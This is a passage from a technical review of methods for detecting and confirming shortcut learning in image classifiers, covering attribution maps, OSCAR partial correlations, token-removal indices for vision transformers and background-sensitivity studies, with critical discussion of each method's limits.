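The study also included TCAV, which uses concept vectors, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it did not reveal reliance on blur. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate a problem. For influence functions, when a spurious model was given a test image that contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it.

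### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess a classifier of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. The table gives the median ratings.

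| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A useful explanation would lower the rating of the spurious model but not that of the normal one. Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Participants were less inclined to recommend the model but didn't reject it. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

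When people saw TCAV or no explanation, the warning also lowered the normal model's median from 4 to 3. With SmoothGrad, the warning didn't lower the normal model's median, but it didn't help people reject the spurious model either. With influence functions, the median was 3 in all four conditions, so they didn't visibly help people tell the models apart.

### Methods the study left out

The models were a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, and all four attribution methods use gradients. The results therefore don't directly cover vision transformers or Shapley values over superpixels.

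Removal-based methods might be better at confirming that a model relies on a tag. Covering the tag should often change a spurious model's prediction but rarely a normal model's, since the spurious score already measures the effect of adding the tag. This would reduce false alarms, but only if one region matched the tag. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms, which isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the images and were ineffective for stripes and blur. The filler can also distort the result. For example, filling a removed region with blur would add the signal that a blur-reliant model responds to.

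Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, did include a Shapley method. They planted three kinds of confounder in a chest X-ray task and tested five post-hoc methods along with Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. SHAP and Attri-Net did best, and the researchers consider both reliable for identifying faulty behaviour. This suggests that the choice of method matters more than the 2022 study alone would imply. However, the researchers chose the signals themselves, so the results don't show whether these methods can find unknown ones.

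### Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the three measures are hard to interpret. Different kinds of explanation need different similarity functions, so a score for heatmaps can't be compared with one for concepts. The measures also have no score that indicates a useless explanation.

To show this, they constructed artificial heatmaps for a task with two simple shapes and a planted stripe. Ideal heatmaps highlighted the stripe whenever a spurious model used it, while random heatmaps contained only noise. The random heatmaps had a known-signal score of 0.965, almost as high as the 1.000 for the ideal ones.

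Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images have a similarity close to zero. The scaling of the maps probably explains the conflict. The similarity index contains small constants that push it towards 1 when both images have very little contrast, so faint noise can score as similar to almost any faint map.

The alternative that Cardozo and colleagues propose replaces the similarity function with a classifier:

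1. Train 100 spurious and 100 clean models from different random starting weights.
2. Use 70 models of each kind to produce explanations, and train a classifier to predict from an explanation whether its model was spurious.
3. Test the classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score.

A score of 0.5 is chance level and means that the classifier found nothing useful in the explanations. The idea comes from information theory. For a sufficiently good classifier, the loss $\ell$ in bits is approximately

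$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{spurious}}, P_{\text{clean}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of explanations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because their classifiers were often not good enough for the approximation to hold. On the artificial heatmaps, the score was 0.823 for ideal maps and 0.512 for noise.

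They then tested Integrated Gradients on two datasets of computer-generated shapes. The hardest images are those that neither contain the signal nor belong to the class it was planted in.

| Signal | dSprites: all images | dSprites: hardest images | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
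| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Even on the hardest images, the maps contained information about whether the model relied on a spurious signal. On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right, although Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious clue in the maps. They conclude that explanations contain information about spurious signals that people often can't see.

The result doesn't contradict the study with 200 participants, because the classifier learned from the explanations of 140 models, each labelled spurious or clean, and all the spurious ones relied on the same signal. An auditor looking for an unknown signal has no such examples. The classifier may also have detected some other trace of training on altered images rather than reliance on the signal.

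Accuracy alone doesn't show how often the classifier wrongly flags explanations from clean models, which matters when the goal is to confirm that a model is sound. An accuracy of 0.8 could mean that the classifier flags 20% of clean models' explanations as spurious, or that it flags none of them and misses 40% of the spurious ones.

### Confirming reliance on a known attribute

More recent methods combine the maps of many images, since a pattern may be hard to see in any single map. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, present OSCAR, which tests for reliance on an attribute such as a person's sex. It requires labels for that attribute and works as follows:

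1. Train two models besides the one under audit. A reference model learns the same task from data balanced by the attribute, and an attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself.
2. Make a map of every test image for each of the three models, and rank the image regions by their average score.
3. Take each region's median rank over the whole test set, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Correlate the audited model's ranking with the attribute model's ranking after removing what the reference model's ranking explains.

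The last step is a partial correlation. With $T$ for the audited model, $A$ for the attribute model and $R$ for the reference model, it equals

$$\rho_{TA\cdot R} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TR}\,\rho_{AR}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TR}^2)(1-\rho_{AR}^2)}}$$

Suppose the audited and attribute models each have a correlation of 0.8 with the reference model. A correlation of 0.64 between them is then no more than expected, and their partial correlation, controlling for the reference, is zero. If their correlation is instead 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.72, which suggests that both use regions the reference model doesn't need.

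In one experiment, the models learned to recognise blond hair from photographs in which 99.5% of blond people were women and 99.5% of the others were men. The partial correlation was about 0.96 for a ResNet-50 and 0.85 for InceptionV3, another convolutional network. The regions that contributed most included the lower part of the face.

A simpler check, measuring accuracy by group, would also have exposed these models. On a test set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women, the ResNet-50's accuracy in its worst group was only 21%. OSCAR adds to this by showing where the shortcut lies. To test whether that location was right, Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of the shortcut regions inside the ResNet-50 and increased that of the task regions. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 75%, whereas shuffled weights left it at 21%, which is strong evidence for the location in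 faces. The evidence is weak for chest X-rays, where the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30%, and InceptionV3 got slightly worse.

Most of the experiments used convolutional networks and Grad-CAM. The researchers also applied OSCAR to a vision transformer with AttnLRP and found similar patterns.

OSCAR compares the same positions across images, so the images must be roughly aligned. Segment attribution tables, which Hinns and Martens (2025) introduce in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid this by grouping scores by what a region shows. A segmentation model outlines named parts such as "eyes" or "mane", and the table records the average score per pixel in each part:

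$$\bar a_k = \frac{1}{|M_k|}\sum_{p \in M_k} A_p$$

$M_k$ is the set of pixels in part $k$, and $A_p$ is the attribution score of pixel $p$. Averaging or ranking these values over many images shows which parts usually matter most, wherever they appear.

Hinns and Martens trained simple convolutional networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. They varied the proportion of zebra pictures with the watermark, then made relevance propagation maps of test images that all had it. Once about 15% of the zebra pictures had the watermark, the tables clearly showed its influence. Accuracy changed little until the proportion exceeded 25%. In the extreme case, the network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every picture without one as a horse.

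The tables thus revealed the shortcut before accuracy did, but the researchers had replaced "neck" with "watermark" in the list of 12 parts they asked the segmentation model to find. An auditor who hadn't thought of watermarks might have left that entry out, and the table would then have had no row for it. The experiment therefore shows that the tables can confirm a suspected signal. The study tested no vision transformers.

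### Finding signals that nobody has named

Sometimes an auditor suspects an attribute but doesn't know which image features reveal it. OSCAR's single ranking can hide features that matter only in some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the partial correlations for each image separately. Each image gets a shortcut map, which shows regions where the audited and attribute models agree beyond what the reference model explains. It also gets a task map, which does the same for the audited and reference models. The method then sorts images with similar pairs of maps into groups, usually eight.

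The researchers tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on five datasets. For the transformer, they mainly used AttnLRP. In one group of face photographs, the transformer misclassified nine of the ten pictures that matched the group best. Most of the ten showed blond men, who were rare in its training data. Across the datasets, the 20% of new images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the errors.

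A shortcut map that helps find errors may not show what causes them. If it does mark the regions that mislead the model, masking those regions should narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. The table gives this gap for ViT-B/16 in percentage points and shows how masking different regions changed it. Negative changes mean a smaller gap.

| Dataset and spurious attribute | Original gap | Shortcut regions masked | Task regions masked | Random regions masked |
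|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, gender | 23.7 | +4.4 | +50.7 | +8.8 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, sex | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Waterbirds, background | 41.6 | +0.9 | +40.3 | +12.3 |
| Camelyon17 tissue samples, hospital | 31.6 | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| ISIC2019 skin lesions, image source | 38.2 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

Masking the shortcut regions narrowed the gap on only two datasets, and on skin lesions, masking the task regions worked about as well. The task maps usually marked something the model needed, but only the chest X-ray results clearly support the shortcut maps. Achara and colleagues point out that masking may itself disturb the model. When they instead weakened shortcut regions and strengthened task regions inside the transformer, the gap narrowed on all five datasets, by 3 to 13 points. Some of that improvement may come from strengthening the task regions.

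A shortcut map can also highlight regions that are unimportant to both models, because two models count as agreeing when both rank a region lower than the reference predicts, as well as when both rank it higher. The method can reveal unexpected image features, but each analysis starts from one known attribute.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address the case where the inspected image lacks the planted signal. They added a red square to the corner of sheep pictures and trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. In one such picture, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. This didn't reveal the problem, and no other map of that picture could have highlighted the missing square.

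Their method looks for the cause in the training images. It first scores each training image by how similarly it and the test image would change the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

$L$ is the loss, and $z$ is an image with its label. A high score $S$ means another training step on the training image should also reduce the error on the test image. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels shows which parts of that image affect the score. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the gradient map highlighted the square.

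This test comes closer to finding an unknown signal than the others, since nobody has to name the square or label the images that contain it. But an auditor needs the training data and a suspicious prediction to start from, and must recognise the highlighted square as a flaw. Bacha and George knew what they had planted and didn't test whether other people would notice it. They also show maps for vision transformers, but they ran the red square experiment only on the ResNet-18.

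A separate test supports the maps themselves. Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring 10% of a training image's pixels and trained a small convolutional network on the result for one step. Across 1,000 pairs of training and test images, the loss on the test image fell by an average of 0.156, compared with 0.083 when they kept random pixels.

### Clearing a sound model

To show that a model doesn't rely on a signal, a method must give a low score when the model ignores it, even if the signal is visible or the model can detect it. In the OSCAR experiments, a simple classifier could predict gender from the internal features of the biased ResNet-50 with an AUROC of 0.98, and from those of the balanced reference model with an AUROC of 0.97. Treating the presence of this information as proof of a shortcut would therefore have flagged both models.

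OSCAR's partial correlation did better. Achara and colleagues increased counterexamples, such as blond men, from 0.5% to 40% of the training images. As the models became less biased, the partial correlation fell towards zero on chest X-rays and became negative on faces.

OSCAR could still make the audited model look sounder than it is if the reference model uses the same shortcut, because the calculation removes the part they share. The researchers acknowledge that balanced training doesn't guarantee a reference model free of shortcuts. The significance test may also find a significant correlation too easily, because it shuffles regions as if they were independent. Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 produces only a 7 by 7 grid, which OSCAR enlarges and can divide into 196 or more regions, so neighbouring regions have closely related scores.

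Even a correct low score rules out reliance only on the attribute tested. A hospital's X-ray classifier could score low for sex and still rely on the hospital's tag.

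## Spurious regions in ImageNet: removing one token at a time

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2026), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues use the boxes that people have drawn around the objects in ImageNet as a reference, because ordinary photographs contain no planted signal to check a map against. If the tokens that matter most to a vision transformer lie outside the box, the model may be relying on a spurious feature.

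### Two ratios

The method drops each of the 196 patch tokens in turn and records how far the model's probability for the correct class falls. This gives every token $k$ a leave-one-out score $z_k$. Two ratios, the average and maximum token spuriosity index, compare the scores outside the box with those inside:

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{k \in \text{out}}\, z_k}{\mathrm{mean}_{k \in \text{in}}\, z_k}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in \text{out}}\, z_k}{\max_{k \in \text{in}}\, z_k}$$

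In a simplified example, the photograph of the sailing boat has only ten tokens, four of them inside the box. One of the six tokens outside the box contains a photographer's watermark.

| Tokens | Scores | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | 0.06, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Outside the box | 0.09 (watermark), 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A-TSI is 0.02/0.03 = 0.67 and M-TSI is 0.09/0.06 = 1.5. Kang and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a sign of spurious correlations, and only M-TSI meets that criterion for this picture. They prefer M-TSI because averaging over many tokens can hide a single influential one.

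Neither ratio measures how much the tokens matter in absolute terms. Scores of 0.002 outside the box and 0.001 inside it give an M-TSI of 2, although removing either token changes almost nothing. When the scores inside the box are close to zero, the ratio can become very large.

### Results for three training methods

Kang and colleagues tested three versions of ViT-B/16. One was trained on labelled images. The other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained without labels. DINO trains one network to match the output of another, and MAE trains a network to reconstruct missing parts of images. The researchers excluded 11,221 validation images whose bounding boxes cover more than 160 tokens. All three models classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one model misclassified each of the other 12,458.

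| Average index | Images | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-TSI | All models correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| M-TSI | At least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| A-TSI | All models correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| A-TSI | At least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO had the lowest average in every row. The three models share an architecture, so the difference probably comes from their training. However, individual scores varied widely around these averages. For the model trained with labels, M-TSI on the correctly classified images had a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.76.

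In some high-scoring images, the most influential tokens lay on a watermark. The method can therefore draw attention to a feature nobody has named, but Kang and colleagues don't report how many of the high scores come from watermarks.

They also averaged M-TSI by class. Among correctly classified images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" were the top three classes for all three models, with averages between 2.56 and 4.99. Among misclassified images, "cockatoo" ranked first for both DINO and MAE, with averages above 7. There are only about 12 misclassified images per class, so one or two extreme ratios could put a class at the top.

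### Do correct predictions depend less on the outside?

Kang and colleagues conclude that correctly classified images contain fewer spurious features. The overall M-TSI averages support this for all three models, but A-TSI supports it only for DINO. For the other two models, A-TSI was higher on correctly classified images, at 0.54 against 0.51 for the model trained with labels and 0.61 against 0.49 for MAE.

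The M-TSI result also depends on the size of the box.

| Tokens in the box | Trained with labels: all correct | Trained with labels: at least one wrong | MAE: all correct | MAE: at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

For boxes of more than 80 tokens, these two models had higher M-TSI on the images that all the models got right. Only DINO had lower M-TSI on those images at every box size.

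Part of the overall difference seems to come from object size, since the averages imply that small objects are more common in the images with errors. Weighting the four size groups equally shrinks the gap in M-TSI from 0.30 to 0.19 for the model trained with labels, from 0.48 to 0.36 for DINO, and from 0.16 to 0.07 for MAE.

M-TSI would tend to be higher for small objects even if the scores were random. With the 196 scores shuffled at random, the highest would land outside a 20-token box 90% of the time, but outside a 140-token box only 29% of the time. Kang and colleagues interpret the higher values for small objects as a sign that M-TSI detects spurious correlations better there, but some of the increase is due to box size alone.

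The scores have a further problem on images that a model gets wrong, because they measure support for the correct class rather than the class the model chose. If a model calls a boat an aeroplane because of the sky, the fall in its probability for "boat" doesn't show what made it choose "aeroplane". A high M-TSI on such an image is therefore poor evidence that a spurious feature caused the error.

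### Spurious features and false alarms

After looking through several hundred images, Kang and colleagues attribute high scores to four causes. Only some of these involve a spurious feature.

| Cause | Example | Spurious feature or false alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty boxes | A box around a few plants in a field of rapeseed | False alarm, because the tokens outside also show rapeseed |
| Secondary objects | People, uniforms and helmets in sports pictures | Probably a spurious feature |
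| Tiny objects | A ball that fits into a single token | Could be either |
| Near-identical classes | "Space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" | Mostly a false alarm, because the pictures themselves are almost the same |

The model often does depend on context when the object is tiny. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that spurious background cues in ImageNet tend to be stronger for small objects. But the model may have no alternative. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) notes that the puck is often not visible after the test pictures are cropped. A model that still predicts "puck" must be using the rink or the players, and the test picture is as much at fault as the model.

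The space bar is part of a larger object, and its box leaves out the surrounding keys, which help anyone to recognise the bar. The other two top-ranked classes are very small objects. The ranking is therefore a better guide to which labels need inspection than to which classes have the worst shortcuts.

Kang and colleagues repeated the calculation with object outlines for 12,419 images to check whether loose boxes distort the results. In most cases the indices changed by less than 0.05. A-TSI usually fell, while M-TSI usually rose slightly because a tight outline can exclude influential tokens near the object's edge. The indices changed more for diagonal or sparse objects, whose boxes contain a lot of background. The exact border therefore usually matters little, but outlines are no better than boxes for determining whether the evidence outside them is spurious.

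They also fine-tuned the three models to classify invasive breast masses in mammograms and compared tokens inside and outside the breast. In some images, influential tokens lay outside the breast, such as on fatty tissue of the chest. A clinician would want to know about these images, but the evidence is only selected examples. Since the whole breast counts as the correct region, a model could get a low score while relying on breast tissue unrelated to the mass.

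### What single tokens miss

Redundancy gave the boat and the water low leave-one-out scores, and it also occurs within a single feature. If a lake covers 60 tokens, removing one leaves 59 tokens of lake, so every water token may score near zero even when the model depends heavily on water. A watermark that fits into one or two tokens is much easier to detect. A-TSI doesn't solve the problem, because it averages the same low scores.

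M-TSI can also overstate the importance of the background. If many parts of a large boat are each enough to recognise it, the scores inside the box will be low, and a minor background detail can push M-TSI above 1.

Kang and colleagues point out that the leave-one-out score is one term of the Shapley value. However, that term has a weight of only 1/196. In their tests, removing the most influential token lowered the probability of the correct class by only 0.06 on average for the model trained with labels, 0.05 for DINO and 0.03 for MAE. Removing the 20 most influential tokens together lowered it by 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

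These drops were larger than those from removing the tokens that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This is to be expected, since the token-removal method chose its tokens by the effect of removing them.

A second check is less affected by redundancy because it disturbs a whole region at once. For 4,375 images from 20 classes, Kang and colleagues added noise either to the features that people had marked as essential or to everything else. They divided the fall in probability caused by noise elsewhere by the fall caused by noise on the essential features, then checked whether this ratio and the token indices fell on the same side of 1. The two methods agreed on 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending on the model and index. This is weaker support than it may seem, because two methods that each flagged a fifth of the images independently would agree on 68% of them.

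A background token may score high because it holds information about the rest of the image, as high-norm tokens do, rather than because the model uses what the background shows. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) presents evidence that vision transformers spread information about the object into background tokens.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their indices against known spurious correlations. Because the indices rely on boxes, they also miss spurious features on the object itself, such as graffiti on a freight car.

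### Pictures with only the spurious feature

Neuhaus and colleagues avoid boxes by looking for real photographs that contain a spurious feature but not the object. They call a feature harmful if it is enough by itself to make the model predict the class. A bird feeder, for example, can make a classifier predict "hummingbird" when there is no bird in the picture.

The search for spurious features began by splitting the class score of a ResNet-50 into components that vary among the training images of a class. A person then reviewed ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, along with example images and Grad-CAM maps, which took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. Because the search started without a list of suspected features, it is closer to discovery than most tests with planted signals, though a person still had to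 recognise each feature as irrelevant.

For each of 100 of these features, they collected 75 photographs that showed the feature without the object. Their score is how often a picture of the object gets a higher probability for its class than one of these photographs does, averaged over the classes. A model that ignores the spurious features should score close to 1. ViT-B scored 0.850 when trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.917 when first trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. The ResNet-50 used for the search scored 0.630.

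These figures may make transformers look better than they are, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four convolutional networks mistook it for the class.

### Switching off one feature inside the model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way to find such a feature inside a vision transformer and switch it off. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the token vectors at each layer, which gave them a list of features such as "graffiti" or "wheel". They then estimated how much an earlier feature $u$ contributes to the class score through a later feature $d$:

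$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u - u')$$

Here $m$ is the class score relative to the average over all classes, and $u'$ is the feature's median value. Suppose the graffiti feature is 2 above its median, each unit of it raises a "freight car" feature by 0.75, and each unit of the freight car feature adds 2 to the class score. Graffiti then contributes 2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3 to the class score through the freight car feature. The method picks the most important features in the last layer and works backwards, keeping the earlier features that contribute most to those already chosen.

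The researchers applied this to one image from each of seven ImageNet classes for which Neuhaus and colleagues had reported spurious features. They kept three features per layer, picked out the spurious one by hand and switched it off. The features were:

- bird feeder (hummingbird)
- graffiti (freight car)
- eucalyptus (koala)
- water jet (fireboat)
- label (hard disc)
- houses and river (gondola)
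- tennis court and player (racket)

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score on pictures with only the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature per class switched off | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Neuhaus and colleagues propose a remedy called SpuFix, which uses all the training images of a class. Switching off one feature found in a single image was nearly as effective, and closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score. This result is much stronger evidence than a high M-TSI, because it shows that changing the suspected feature changes how the model responds to new photographs. Switching off the feature also avoids the redundancy between neighbouring tokens, since the graffiti feature represents graffiti anywhere in the image. By contrast, removing a concept vector from a vision transformer hardly helped in the experiments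 of Pahde and colleagues.

Overall accuracy was unchanged, but the seven classes have only about 350 of the 50,000 validation images, so even a fall of 0.001, or about 50 images, could mean a serious loss in those classes. Accuracy for each of the seven would show whether this happened. The researchers also knew which spurious feature to expect, so the experiment confirms known shortcuts but doesn't test whether the method would reveal unknown ones.

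None of the seven classes has one of the ten highest M-TSI averages for any of the three models that Kang and colleagues tested. For freight cars and hard discs, this may be because graffiti and labels lie inside the box. Class averages can also dilute a feature that appears in few images. For example, Neuhaus and colleagues found a fully visible bird feeder in 15% of the hummingbird pictures in the training data.

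### How much vision transformers rely on backgrounds

An earlier approach measured reliance on backgrounds without attribution maps. In 2022, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise either to the object or to the background and compared the model's accuracy in the two cases, $a_{\text{fg}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$. With $\bar a$ for the average of the two, they define relative foreground sensitivity as

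$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

If accuracy is 0.9 with a noisy background and 0.7 with a noisy object, the result is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative value would mean the background mattered more.

On average, models were more sensitive to the object than to the background, and vision transformers became more so as the noise increased. But DeiT, which has a similar architecture but was trained differently, had a much lower foreground sensitivity than the standard ViT. Grad-CAM maps hardly reflected these differences, since their average overlap with the objects was similar across models.

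In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including ViT-B/16, by separating objects from their backgrounds. Accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percentage points when they put the objects on plain or noisy backgrounds. When they removed the object and filled in the hole, six representative models still identified it correctly in 13.3% of images on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The models therefore get most of their evidence from the object, but the background alone is sometimes enough to identify it.

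Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects into other scenes. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the backgrounds least similar to the object's usual ones than on the most similar. Because pasting can leave artefacts and some objects are harder to recognise than others, the researchers adjusted for placement, size and the difficulty of each object and background. This reduced the average gap from 14.5 to 9.9 points, but it remained clear in every model.

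In some of ViT-B/16's errors, many patch tokens still indicated the correct object at the last layer, although the class token didn't. The correct class was among the model's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. A map that highlighted the object could be accurate about the patch tokens without showing why the prediction was wrong.

Pre-training without labels doesn't reliably reduce dependence on backgrounds, despite DINO's low M-TSI. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a later model, was more sensitive to background changes than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), three ViT-B/16 encoders trained on images and text lost 17 to 19 points when the background came from a random class.

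The dependence can be much stronger when the training data contain a consistent shortcut. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on bird photographs whose backgrounds usually matched the type of bird, and on skin photographs in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Average accuracy was 87% on the birds and 83% on the skin photographs, but accuracy in the worst group was only 65% and 16%. Worst-group accuracy was similar for a ResNet-50, at 63% and 22%.

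Le and colleagues then looked for individual neurons responsible for the shortcut. They used Grad-CAM to map what each neuron in the second-to-last layer responds to, and defined its neuron spurious score as the share of the highlighted area that lies on the spurious feature. If 16 of a neuron's 20 highlighted squares are on the coloured patch, it scores 0.8 for that image. On the skin photographs, neurons in the convolutional network ResNet-18 had average scores from 0 to 0.8, so some clearly focused on the patch. The transformer's neurons averaged only 0.23, and they found no clear group of spurious neurons among them.

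The transformer relied on the patch despite these low scores, since its accuracy in the worst group was 16%. Le and colleagues suggest that attention mixes the patch and the lesion in the same neurons. Grad-CAM, which can misplace evidence held in late tokens, may also have lowered the scores. When they retrained only the final classification layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 76%, while the average neuron score rose only from 0.23 to 0.26. The score measures where neurons respond, but the model's reliance on the patch depended largely on how the last layer combined their outputs.
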